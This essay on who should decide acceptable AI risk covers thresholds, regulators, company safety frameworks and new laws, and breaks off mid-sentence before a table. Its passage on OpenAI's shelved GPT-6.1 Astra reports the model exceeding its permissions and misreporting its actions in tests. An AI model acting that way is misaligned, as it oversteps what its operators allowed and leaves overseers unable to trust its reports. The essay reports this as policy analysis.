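# Who Should Decide How Much AI Risk Is Acceptable: Specialists or the Public at Risk

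## What it means to call a risk acceptable

Acceptable risk is an old problem in the regulation of dangerous technologies. No regulator can make aircraft or chemical plants perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much danger their benefits justify. The same problem now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems among the harms that could follow. Such harms would reach people who had never used the systems.

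A company that releases a frontier AI system has already decided how much risk to accept. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, it may be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. People disagree about whether this is a technical decision for specialists or a democratic one for those who would bear the harm. That disagreement is hard to follow without some vocabulary.

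### Size, acceptance and authority

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from an international safety standard. The definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which people call something risky because it is likely to go wrong or because it would be dreadful if it did. A risk estimate is a claim about how likely and how severe a harm is, such as "This model raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by one in a thousand." The claim may be true or false, even if nobody can check it.

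Risk acceptance is the decision to allow an estimated risk, given its benefits, its alternatives and who bears it. Professional risk managers separate this decision from the estimate. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, risk analysis works out how large a risk is, and risk evaluation then compares the result with criteria that the organisation chose beforehand. In ordinary speech, people combine the two. An official who announces that a risk is acceptable has made both a claim about its size and a decision about whether to allow it, usually without distinguishing them.

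Who has the authority to decide is a separate question. A surgeon may be right about the dangers of an operation, and right that it is worth having, but still needs the patient's permission. No stage of the standard process settles who should choose the criteria. Estimating and deciding also overlap more than the process suggests, because a scientist who judges how much evidence is enough has to weigh the consequences of being wrong, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

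### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm above which a risk is not accepted. The best-known one comes from American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large aircraft to show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA's guidance circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) quantifies "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one in a billion. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion flight hours.

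The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic, which starts with a target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and the target is divided equally among them, each may contribute 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers can debate whether 100 is the right count, but the accident target is a judgment about how safe flying ought to be, and tests can't determine it. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it treats meeting the numerical guideline as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough.

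Nobody can yet do this arithmetic for AI with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few past incidents, so assessors have to rely on modelling and expert judgement, and that the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. When the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, the group discussed similar difficulties. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed.

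AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and publish them in documents called safety frameworks. A capability threshold defines a limit in terms of what an AI system can do, and stands in for a risk threshold. For example, the threshold might be that the system can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A developer can test for that before release, and the results, though imperfect, are much less uncertain than an estimate of how many people will die.

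The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only one part of risk. The danger from a system that can explain how to make a toxin also depends on how many people want to make one, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the system and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company that sets its capability thresholds without reference to risk may tolerate far more danger in one field than in another without noticing. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, do not show up in tests of model performance at all, and they list tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem.

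Koessler and colleagues propose that companies work in the other direction. A company would first say how much risk is too much, then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and use the model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. The company would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability threshold. This seems right as far as it goes. It also makes clear that whoever writes a capability threshold has accepted some level of risk, whether or not they wrote the level down.

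Even a well-drafted limit needs a baseline from which to measure risk. Many developers count only marginal risk, the amount a new system adds to that baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, ten releases could each be accepted as a small increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a disaster, but together add a full point. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline is whatever competitors are about to release, each company may behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to.

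### The three bands

Many safety regulators use two limits, which divide risks into three bands. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, set out the scheme in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE says on its website that the framework dates from 1988 and that its principles have not changed since.

The top band covers unacceptable risks. HSE rules out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. The bottom band covers broadly acceptable risks, which are about as small as those people regard as trivial in daily life. HSE's guideline for its upper limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for any individual. The middle band covers tolerable risks, which an operator may run only after making them "as low as reasonably practicable",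 or ALARP. In practice, the operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The bands combine two moral ideas. The upper limit caps the danger any individual may face, however much others would gain. Inside the tolerable band, decisions depend mostly on weighing costs against benefits. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society as a whole is willing to live with a risk for some benefit, in the belief that someone is controlling it properly, and it distinguishes this from "acceptable". Individuals may still object to having the risk imposed on them, so a regulator can accept a risk, in the sense of allowing it, on behalf of people who do not accept it themselves.

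One of these limits can be traced to a judgment by politicians. HSE regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where specialists had assessed the danger to the surrounding population. Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

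### Two ways to lose a hundred people a year

Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody, while another kills 100 people every year. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year for both, since 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100. If both threaten the same population of 100 million, with the danger spread evenly, each person's risk is also the same.

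| | Rare catastrophe | Steady toll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly risk of death per person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Most likely toll over 50 years | 0 | 5,000 |
| Chance of a million deaths in one event within 50 years | about 1 in 200 | none |

Hardly anyone would treat the hazards alike, as a regulator who looked only at the top two rows would have to, and the obvious reason is the size of the single event. HSE finds that people are more averse to hazards that can kill many at once, and that such events can also destroy trust in the institutions meant to prevent them. The Canvey figure can illustrate how much stricter a limit might be for larger accidents, although HSE intends it only for major industrial sites. If an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely, one that kills a million people may happen no more than once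 in 100 million years. Some regulators are stricter. The Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues cite, requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times less likely, which would limit the million-death accident to once in two trillion years. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk at all, however unlikely.

There is a reasonable case against giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Dying in a crowd is no worse for the victim than dying alone, and a regulator who spends more per death prevented on large accidents will save fewer people with the same budget.

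Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on whether the people exposed to it consented. Most people would accept a hundred deaths a year among mountaineers, who chose to climb, but would find the same number scandalous among children living downwind of a smelter. HSE reports that people who take large risks voluntarily are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they cannot control.

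Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the benefit that comes with it. Electricity kills roughly one in a million people in Britain each year, but HSE notes that it saves many more lives than it takes. A cosmetic that killed people at the same rate would not stay on sale. Benefits are hard to measure, though. Koessler and colleagues recount that maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. The same method would miss much of what AI might contribute to science, because those contributions may never appear in anyone's revenue.

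Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it and who benefits. HSE's figures for domestic gas in the late 1990s put the public's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,510,000, well within the broadly acceptable band. The regulator still took enforcement action, in part because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, in danger. The average over the whole population had hidden this unfairness. Risks can also be unfair between generations, when people alive now take the benefit and leave the risk to their descendants.

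Last, a society that suffers a steady toll of deaths can change its mind after a bad year or two and ban the activity, which stops the deaths. A catastrophe may leave no such opportunity. HSE asks for stricter measures when uncertainty is high and the consequences would be irreversible. A rare catastrophe is also much harder to learn about in advance. Fifty years without an accident would offer little reassurance, because there would be a 95% chance of such a record even if the true yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, ten times the estimate.

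### Why measurement does not settle it

Better science would help with only the last of these difficulties. Even if every figure in the table were known exactly, two people who agreed on all of them could still disagree about which hazard to permit, because one cares more about avoiding disaster and the other about saving the most lives. They might try to settle the matter with a formula that gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents, the deaths of children, or harm to future generations, but they would face the same disagreement when choosing the weights. HSE considered weights of this kind and found no generally agreed values for them.

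Actual limits vary as one would expect if this is so. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Differences in the cost of making things safe may explain some of that hundred-thousandfold gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. A figure with eleven decimal places looks like a measurement, and participants in the OECD discussions thought that numerical thresholds can conceal how many value judgements go into them.

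People's behavior can provide useful evidence about their values. Regulators have studied the risks people take when they drive, for example, and inferred what risks they will accept elsewhere. But someone must still decide whether a person's willingness to drive justifies a company in exposing her to a different danger, so the question of who has the authority to decide remains.

There are two simple answers to the question of who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable. The first is specialists, people with technical knowledge of AI systems or of risk assessment, on the view that those who can estimate a risk should also decide whether to take it. The second is the public at risk, meaning everyone who would suffer the harm if it occurred, whether or not they use the technology or gain from it. For frontier AI, that could be everyone in the world, since companies offer their systems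 globally and the damage could occur anywhere. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. This fits neither answer neatly, because a regulator employs specialists and is accountable, through a government, to only some of the people at risk.

The definitions do not settle whether specialists or the people at risk should decide. Knowing how large a risk is does not by itself entitle anyone to impose it on others, so those who favor specialists need a further argument, perhaps that everyone else would decide much worse. Those who favor the people at risk have to explain how millions of people who disagree, most of whom have never read a risk assessment, could give an answer that a developer or a government could act on.

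## Who sets the limits for AI today

For now, the companies that build frontier AI mostly set their own limits. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had largely defined the thresholds in use, and argued that private companies should not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Laws since then have changed what companies must publish more than who sets the limits.

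### From a test result to a release decision

A safety framework is roughly a set of if-then rules. The company chooses a few dangers to watch for and sets capability thresholds for each. Before a release, its staff test the model and try to draw out the most dangerous performance it can produce. If the model reaches a threshold, the company has to add matching safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter security around the model's files. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company is supposed to hold the model back or stop developing it. A release therefore depends on someone's judgment of the safeguards as well as on the test result.

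OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. Some of its thresholds are fairly exact. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out the threshold for AI self-improvement, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

In September 2026, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds if it lacked adequate safeguards,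 so the company presumably judged that it had them. Outsiders had little basis for checking that judgment, because the same version described OpenAI's security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical models, and OpenAI had declined to define how much security would be enough.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, this time because of how the model behaved. In tests it sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that its improvements were not enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as calling such decisions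 a "trade-off" and saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

It is hard for outsiders to tell what standard the model had to meet. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them. An outsider could agree with the decision, as most probably would, without knowing what the next model must do to pass.

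Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior executives make the final decision to accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At other companies, it is often unclear who can veto a release. Of the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic described in detail an executive with specific responsibility for risk. Seven did not mention involving internal auditors, who in other dangerous industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

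People outside the companies can advise and sometimes test. Only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a process for outsiders to verify that their safeguards against misuse work, and both left it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators find. An executive order described by Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, asks frontier companies to let the US government examine each model first, for at most 30 days, before any other trusted partner receives it. This does not give the government the power to block a release.

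### Whether the companies asked anyone

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI is the most detailed evidence on how companies chose their limits. They scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it had not mentioned the matter, 10% if it had barely acknowledged it, 50% if it had covered it moderately well and 100% if it had met the highest standard. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

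The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for. Analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would know it had reached that limit. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
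| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
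| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they showed signs of having sought outside guidance, including from the public, on how much risk to accept. Almost every company scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and on information from industry forums. No company documented a process for choosing its limit. Yet many of the leading developers had promised at Seoul to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors", as Newman and colleagues note.

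No company stated a full risk threshold, with both a probability and a severity. xAI came close to stating the severity, with a limit for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A company that promises to prevent a disaster of that size has not said whether it would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing it, or one in a million. Google DeepMind declined to set any acceptance criteria for the risk that its own models might pursue the wrong goals, saying its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory.

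These scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company might have consulted regulators at length without mentioning it there. The benchmark is also demanding, since airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop the practices it covers, and the scoring took some judgment. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations do little to explain the result on outside guidance. Reasonable assessors might disagree over whether a company deserves 25% or 50%, but they would be less likely to disagree about a subject its framework never mentions.

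AI companies that set their own limits can also change them. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Such changes may be justified, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. But Stelling and colleagues complain that, without a published record of what changed and why, outsiders can't tell whether a company is fixing a mistake or weakening its commitments.

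Some frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do, which Koessler and colleagues warned about. The earlier version of Anthropic's framework let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, and OpenAI had a similar clause.

### What the law leaves to the developer

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the system's risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". This rule has yet to take effect, and its drafters did not specify who should judge. In practice the provider will judge first, since it runs the risk assessment and in many cases certifies its own compliance. If it follows official technical standards, the committees that write those standards will have already made some of the judgments. In *Acceptable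 Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), written while the law was in draft, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that these decisions involve values, and need guidance from regulators and input from the people affected to be legitimate.

Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice and sending the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers of danger, usually in terms of capabilities. It must justify these tiers, allow a margin of safety, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Under the Code, a company must therefore write down its limit and defend it to a regulator, which is more than most had done before, but the company still proposes the limit. The European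 Commission can object by asking a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate.

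Illinois went a step further in July 2026 with its AI Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed it, lists its main requirements in The Contrarian's *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm*. Companies must develop frameworks to reduce risk, undergo annual audits by independent third parties, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and explain publicly what risks their systems pose. An auditor can establish whether a company is keeping to its safety plan, but an audit requirement does not by itself give anyone outside the company the authority to decide whether the plan accepts too much risk.

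There are fewer limits at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation". In an earlier interview reported by Mint's *AI ‘dangerous on level of nuclear weapons’*, Pritzker called it a "mistake" to let the industry's leaders regulate themselves and wanted Congress to act. Members of both parties in the House have proposed requiring the leading companies to admit outside safety evaluators. OpenAI's lobbyists recently backed the proposal, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*, a Greek account of a Politico article. The proposal would let outsiders see far more of the evidence behind a company's decision, but it would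 not let them make the decision.

### "Some bad things"

Politico published an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 October 2026. It started an unusually direct public argument about who should accept risk on other people's behalf. The reporter had asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. Altman replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and so that people would have agency in how they use it.

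The rest of his answer was more careful than the headlines suggested. In *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, Forster (2026) quotes him as saying he would not give up the technology's openness to guarantee no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with it. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

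This view roughly follows the division that HSE, the British regulator, makes between tolerable and unacceptable risks, but HSE attaches numbers to its bands and Altman gave no probabilities. Nobody can show that a frontier model has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a company that refuses catastrophic risk still has to decide how small a chance it will ignore.

His appeal to agency also covers fewer people than it seems to. It applies to someone who chooses to use a chatbot despite its faults, but not to a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted hack, because the patient made no such choice.

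The replies came from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, asked which bad things Altman had in mind, and suggested tens of millions of lost jobs, a mass surveillance state, a global financial crisis and mass extinction. He then called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?'*. The demand for specifics was fair, although Altman would presumably also call half of the outcomes on Sanders's list catastrophic. Adam Carlson, a pollster quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), made the same complaint more bluntly.

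*Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*, an opinion piece in Cybernews, paraphrases Pritzker as saying that Altman should not be the one to decide for humanity which bad things it has to accept. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said much the same. "I didn't think he got elected to make that decision for us," he said, according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*. Governors also accept some bad things, such as when they raise a speed limit, but voters can remove a governor who gets the balance wrong and have no such power over the head of a private company.

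Altman criticized concentrated control in the same interview. He rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory in San Francisco should hold it, keep everyone safe and decide how to distribute the benefits. The Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* reports that he called this trade-off "completely unacceptable". Wide access gives many people a say in how they use AI, but not in whether a model is safe enough to release.

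### Knowledge, speed and conflict of interest

One argument for letting companies decide is that their engineers built the systems, can test them before anyone else and are best placed to tell whether a safeguard works. Another is that regulators may be too slow. New models appeared almost weekly by the middle of 2025, so a regulator that took a year over each would be assessing products that nobody used any more. Many countries also have no competent regulator. Ramos, a critic of self-regulation, concedes that assessing frontier models within the executive order's 30 days would take "massive public sector expertise" that governments have not yet built.

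These are serious points, but the first two support less than they appear to. A company's knowledge of its model helps it estimate the size of the risk, but doesn't settle whether other people should have to bear that risk. As for speed, someone else could set the limit in advance and leave the company to apply it to each model, as aircraft makers apply a limit they did not choose. The lack of a competent regulator is harder to answer, at least in the short run, because an agency without experts would either approve models without proper scrutiny or block them more or less at random.

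Critics reply that a company's financial stake makes it a poor judge of how much risk is acceptable. Ramos argues that those who profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks and decide how much society should accept. In September 2026 Amodei called for evaluators embedded in the companies, common industry standards and international cooperation. Ramos welcomed the appeal to slow down, but asked who would select the evaluators and whether a body controlled by the industry should make decisions that affect everyone.

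Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, points to Meta, which began setting up its own oversight arrangements around 2018. In Khan's account, these served mainly to hold off government scrutiny, and jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She also rejects the idea that democratic government cannot regulate AI, since Americans have regulated railways, banks, medicines and nuclear power. She thinks prosecutors and courts should start by applying existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices, and that Congress should then consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

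Khan is somewhat unfair to Amodei when she describes his plan as letting companies police themselves, because it included independent evaluators. Amodei has also said that Anthropic tries to design its policy proposals to slow down the most advanced developers, including itself, and to favor smaller rivals. The example of Meta shows that self-regulation can fail badly, but not that it always does.

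OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence on the companies' side. It gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. But the decision is a weaker test than it looks, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, which customers do not want. It was also already under heavy scrutiny after its models had broken into other organizations' systems. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. A conflict of interest matters most in that situation, and it need not involve dishonesty. An executive who sincerely believes that AI will do far more good than harm, and whose company earns money if he is right, will find it easy to believe that a doubtful model is safe enough.

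Governments have interests of their own. Trump has made American leadership in AI a priority and has called people who raise safety concerns "Traitors". Khan herself describes a Congress distorted by political money and an executive branch that no longer enforces the law against the wealthy. Moving the decision from a company to a government would change the conflict of interest without necessarily removing it. The same objection applies to specialists, but only those whose employment gives them something to gain from a release.

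## The case for leaving the decision to specialists

Career officials and the members of an independent commission can have the technical knowledge to judge a release without gaining anything from it. The best-known case for giving such people the decision has nothing to do with AI. American lawyers and policy analysts developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, while they were arguing about pesticides and toxic waste, and it goes roughly like this:

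1. Good decisions about risk need accurate estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are.
2. Lay people misjudge risks systematically, so their errors do not cancel out in a large population.
3. Governments that respond to these errors spend money and attention on small dangers and neglect large ones, and people die who could have been saved.
4. Specialists protected from political pressure would make fewer such errors.
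5. Those specialists should therefore decide which risks are acceptable.

Even if specialists estimate risks more accurately, that alone doesn't show they should decide which risks are acceptable, because someone with a perfect estimate still has to decide whether to run the risk. The claim that more people die when politicians follow public opinion fills part of that gap. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, whatever else they want from a safety regulator, so if the claim is true, following public opinion is a poor way of giving people what they want. This argument appeals to the public's own interests, so it is much harder to dismiss as snobbery.

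### Clean enough to eat

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and soon to join the Supreme Court, argued for leaving decisions about risk to specialists. One of his examples was a case from his own court, in which the parties were fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million to burn the soil at a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. Children could already have safely eaten small amounts of the dirt on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there because the site was a swamp.

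Breyer blamed a cycle in which an alarmed public presses Congress to act, Congress writes rigid laws, and agencies working with uncertain science adopt cautious assumptions that alarm the public again. He wanted a small corps of career officials, with experience in several agencies and in Congress, who would compare risks across the government and move resources to where they would save the most lives. He thought they would need prestige and insulation from politics.

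American priorities appeared to follow public fear. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and experts at the Environmental Protection Agency ranked 31 environmental problems. The agency's efforts matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's ranking. For example, the specialists were worried about radon gas in homes, which hardly troubled the public, and were less worried than the public about hazardous waste sites.

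It is harder to establish how many lives are lost as a result. Tammy Tengs and John Graham (1996) examined 185 life-saving measures on which Americans were spending about $21 billion a year, and calculated that the same money, spent on the most cost-effective of them, could have prevented about 60,000 more deaths annually. Critics of regulation have quoted this figure ever since. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that most of the environmental measures in the underlying data had never taken effect, so they could not have taken money from anything else. The estimate also shows only that the money was badly spent, not that public fear was the reason. Lobbying, habit and the way Congress divides its budget could all produce the same waste.

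Private decisions provide a clearer example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this switch caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. The exact number depends on how many people would have died anyway, but the example supports the case for specialists because people frightened by a vivid danger exposed themselves to a larger one.

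Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, extended the argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He mainly criticized the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators should restrict a suspect technology without waiting for proof of harm. He argued that restrictions carry risks too. A country that bans a pesticide may lose crops, and one that abandons nuclear power may burn more coal. People who fear a technology tend to overlook the danger of forbidding it, so he wanted specialists to set out the costs and benefits of allowing it and of forbidding it. The same point applies to AI, where a delay might also postpone useful medicines.

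### What central banks are allowed to decide

The usual model for such delegation is the central bank. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, gave the reasons for central bank independence in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997). Interest rates are a technical subject, their effects take a long time to appear, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit, so a politician facing an election will be tempted to delay the fight. Blinder wondered whether other policies with these features, such as taxation, might be better run in a similar way.

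Testing a frontier AI model is technical work. A safeguard costs money now, while the disaster it is meant to prevent may be years away or may never come. Voters rarely reward a government for a disaster that did not happen.

Most central banks do not choose their own goals. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence. In AI regulation, the goal would be the risk threshold, and the instruments would be the tests and safeguards that keep a model below it. Under the British arrangement, specialists would have a great deal of power over how to stay below the threshold but would have no say in setting it.

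In the United States, Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment without defining either, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve itself announced that it would aim for 2% inflation. A legislature that told an AI commission to prevent "unacceptable" risk without setting a numerical limit would similarly leave specialists to choose the number.

Inflation figures come out every month, so the public can see when a central bank is failing. But a commission that accepted ten times too much risk of an AI catastrophe could look successful for decades, so voters would have little chance to correct the mistake before a catastrophe.

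### How badly people judge risk

All of this assumes that lay people misjudge risks. Research on the subject grew out of *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), in which the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks society would accept from those it already tolerated, rather than by asking people. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money, using either what participants spent on an activity or what it added to their income. For the same benefit, people seemed to tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as the electricity supply.

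Starr's thousandfold difference became famous, although his data supported it only weakly. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reworked the data in 1975 and got quite different curves. Starr's method also treats existing risks as if people had chosen them. Drivers in the 1960s used cars without good brakes or seat belts partly because manufacturers sold few others. If people misjudge the dangers they face, their behavior reflects those mistakes as well as their preferences.

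In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and two colleagues tested how well people knew the frequency of different causes of death. The subjects were mainly students, along with members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization. In some experiments, participants saw two causes of death and said which was more common and by how much. In others, they learned the yearly death toll from one cause, such as 50,000 from motor accidents or 1,000 from electrocution, and estimated the tolls from 40 other causes.

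People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated quiet ones, such as diabetes. Disease killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, and stroke about 11 times as many as homicide, but people thought the numbers in each pair were about equal. They probably made these errors because people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and newspapers report more murders than strokes.

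This is good evidence of systematic error, but it does not show general ignorance, because people's estimates mostly rose and fell with the true figures. People who are unsure usually guess somewhere near the middle, which partly explains why they overestimated small numbers and underestimated large ones. Those who were given the motor accident figure as an example also gave higher estimates than those given the electrocution figure. A regulator would be unwise to use such estimates, but people might still be able to use the correct figures if someone gave them the list.

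### First or twentieth

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the same group of psychologists then asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses in Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants said that most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already settled at an acceptable level. But they were willing to tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, much as Starr had thought.

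The best-known comparison appeared in *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). It covered 40 League members, 30 students, 25 business and professional people from a local club, and 15 experts in risk assessment. Everyone ordered the 30 items by the risk of dying that each posed to American society as a whole, with 1 as the riskiest. These are some of the results:

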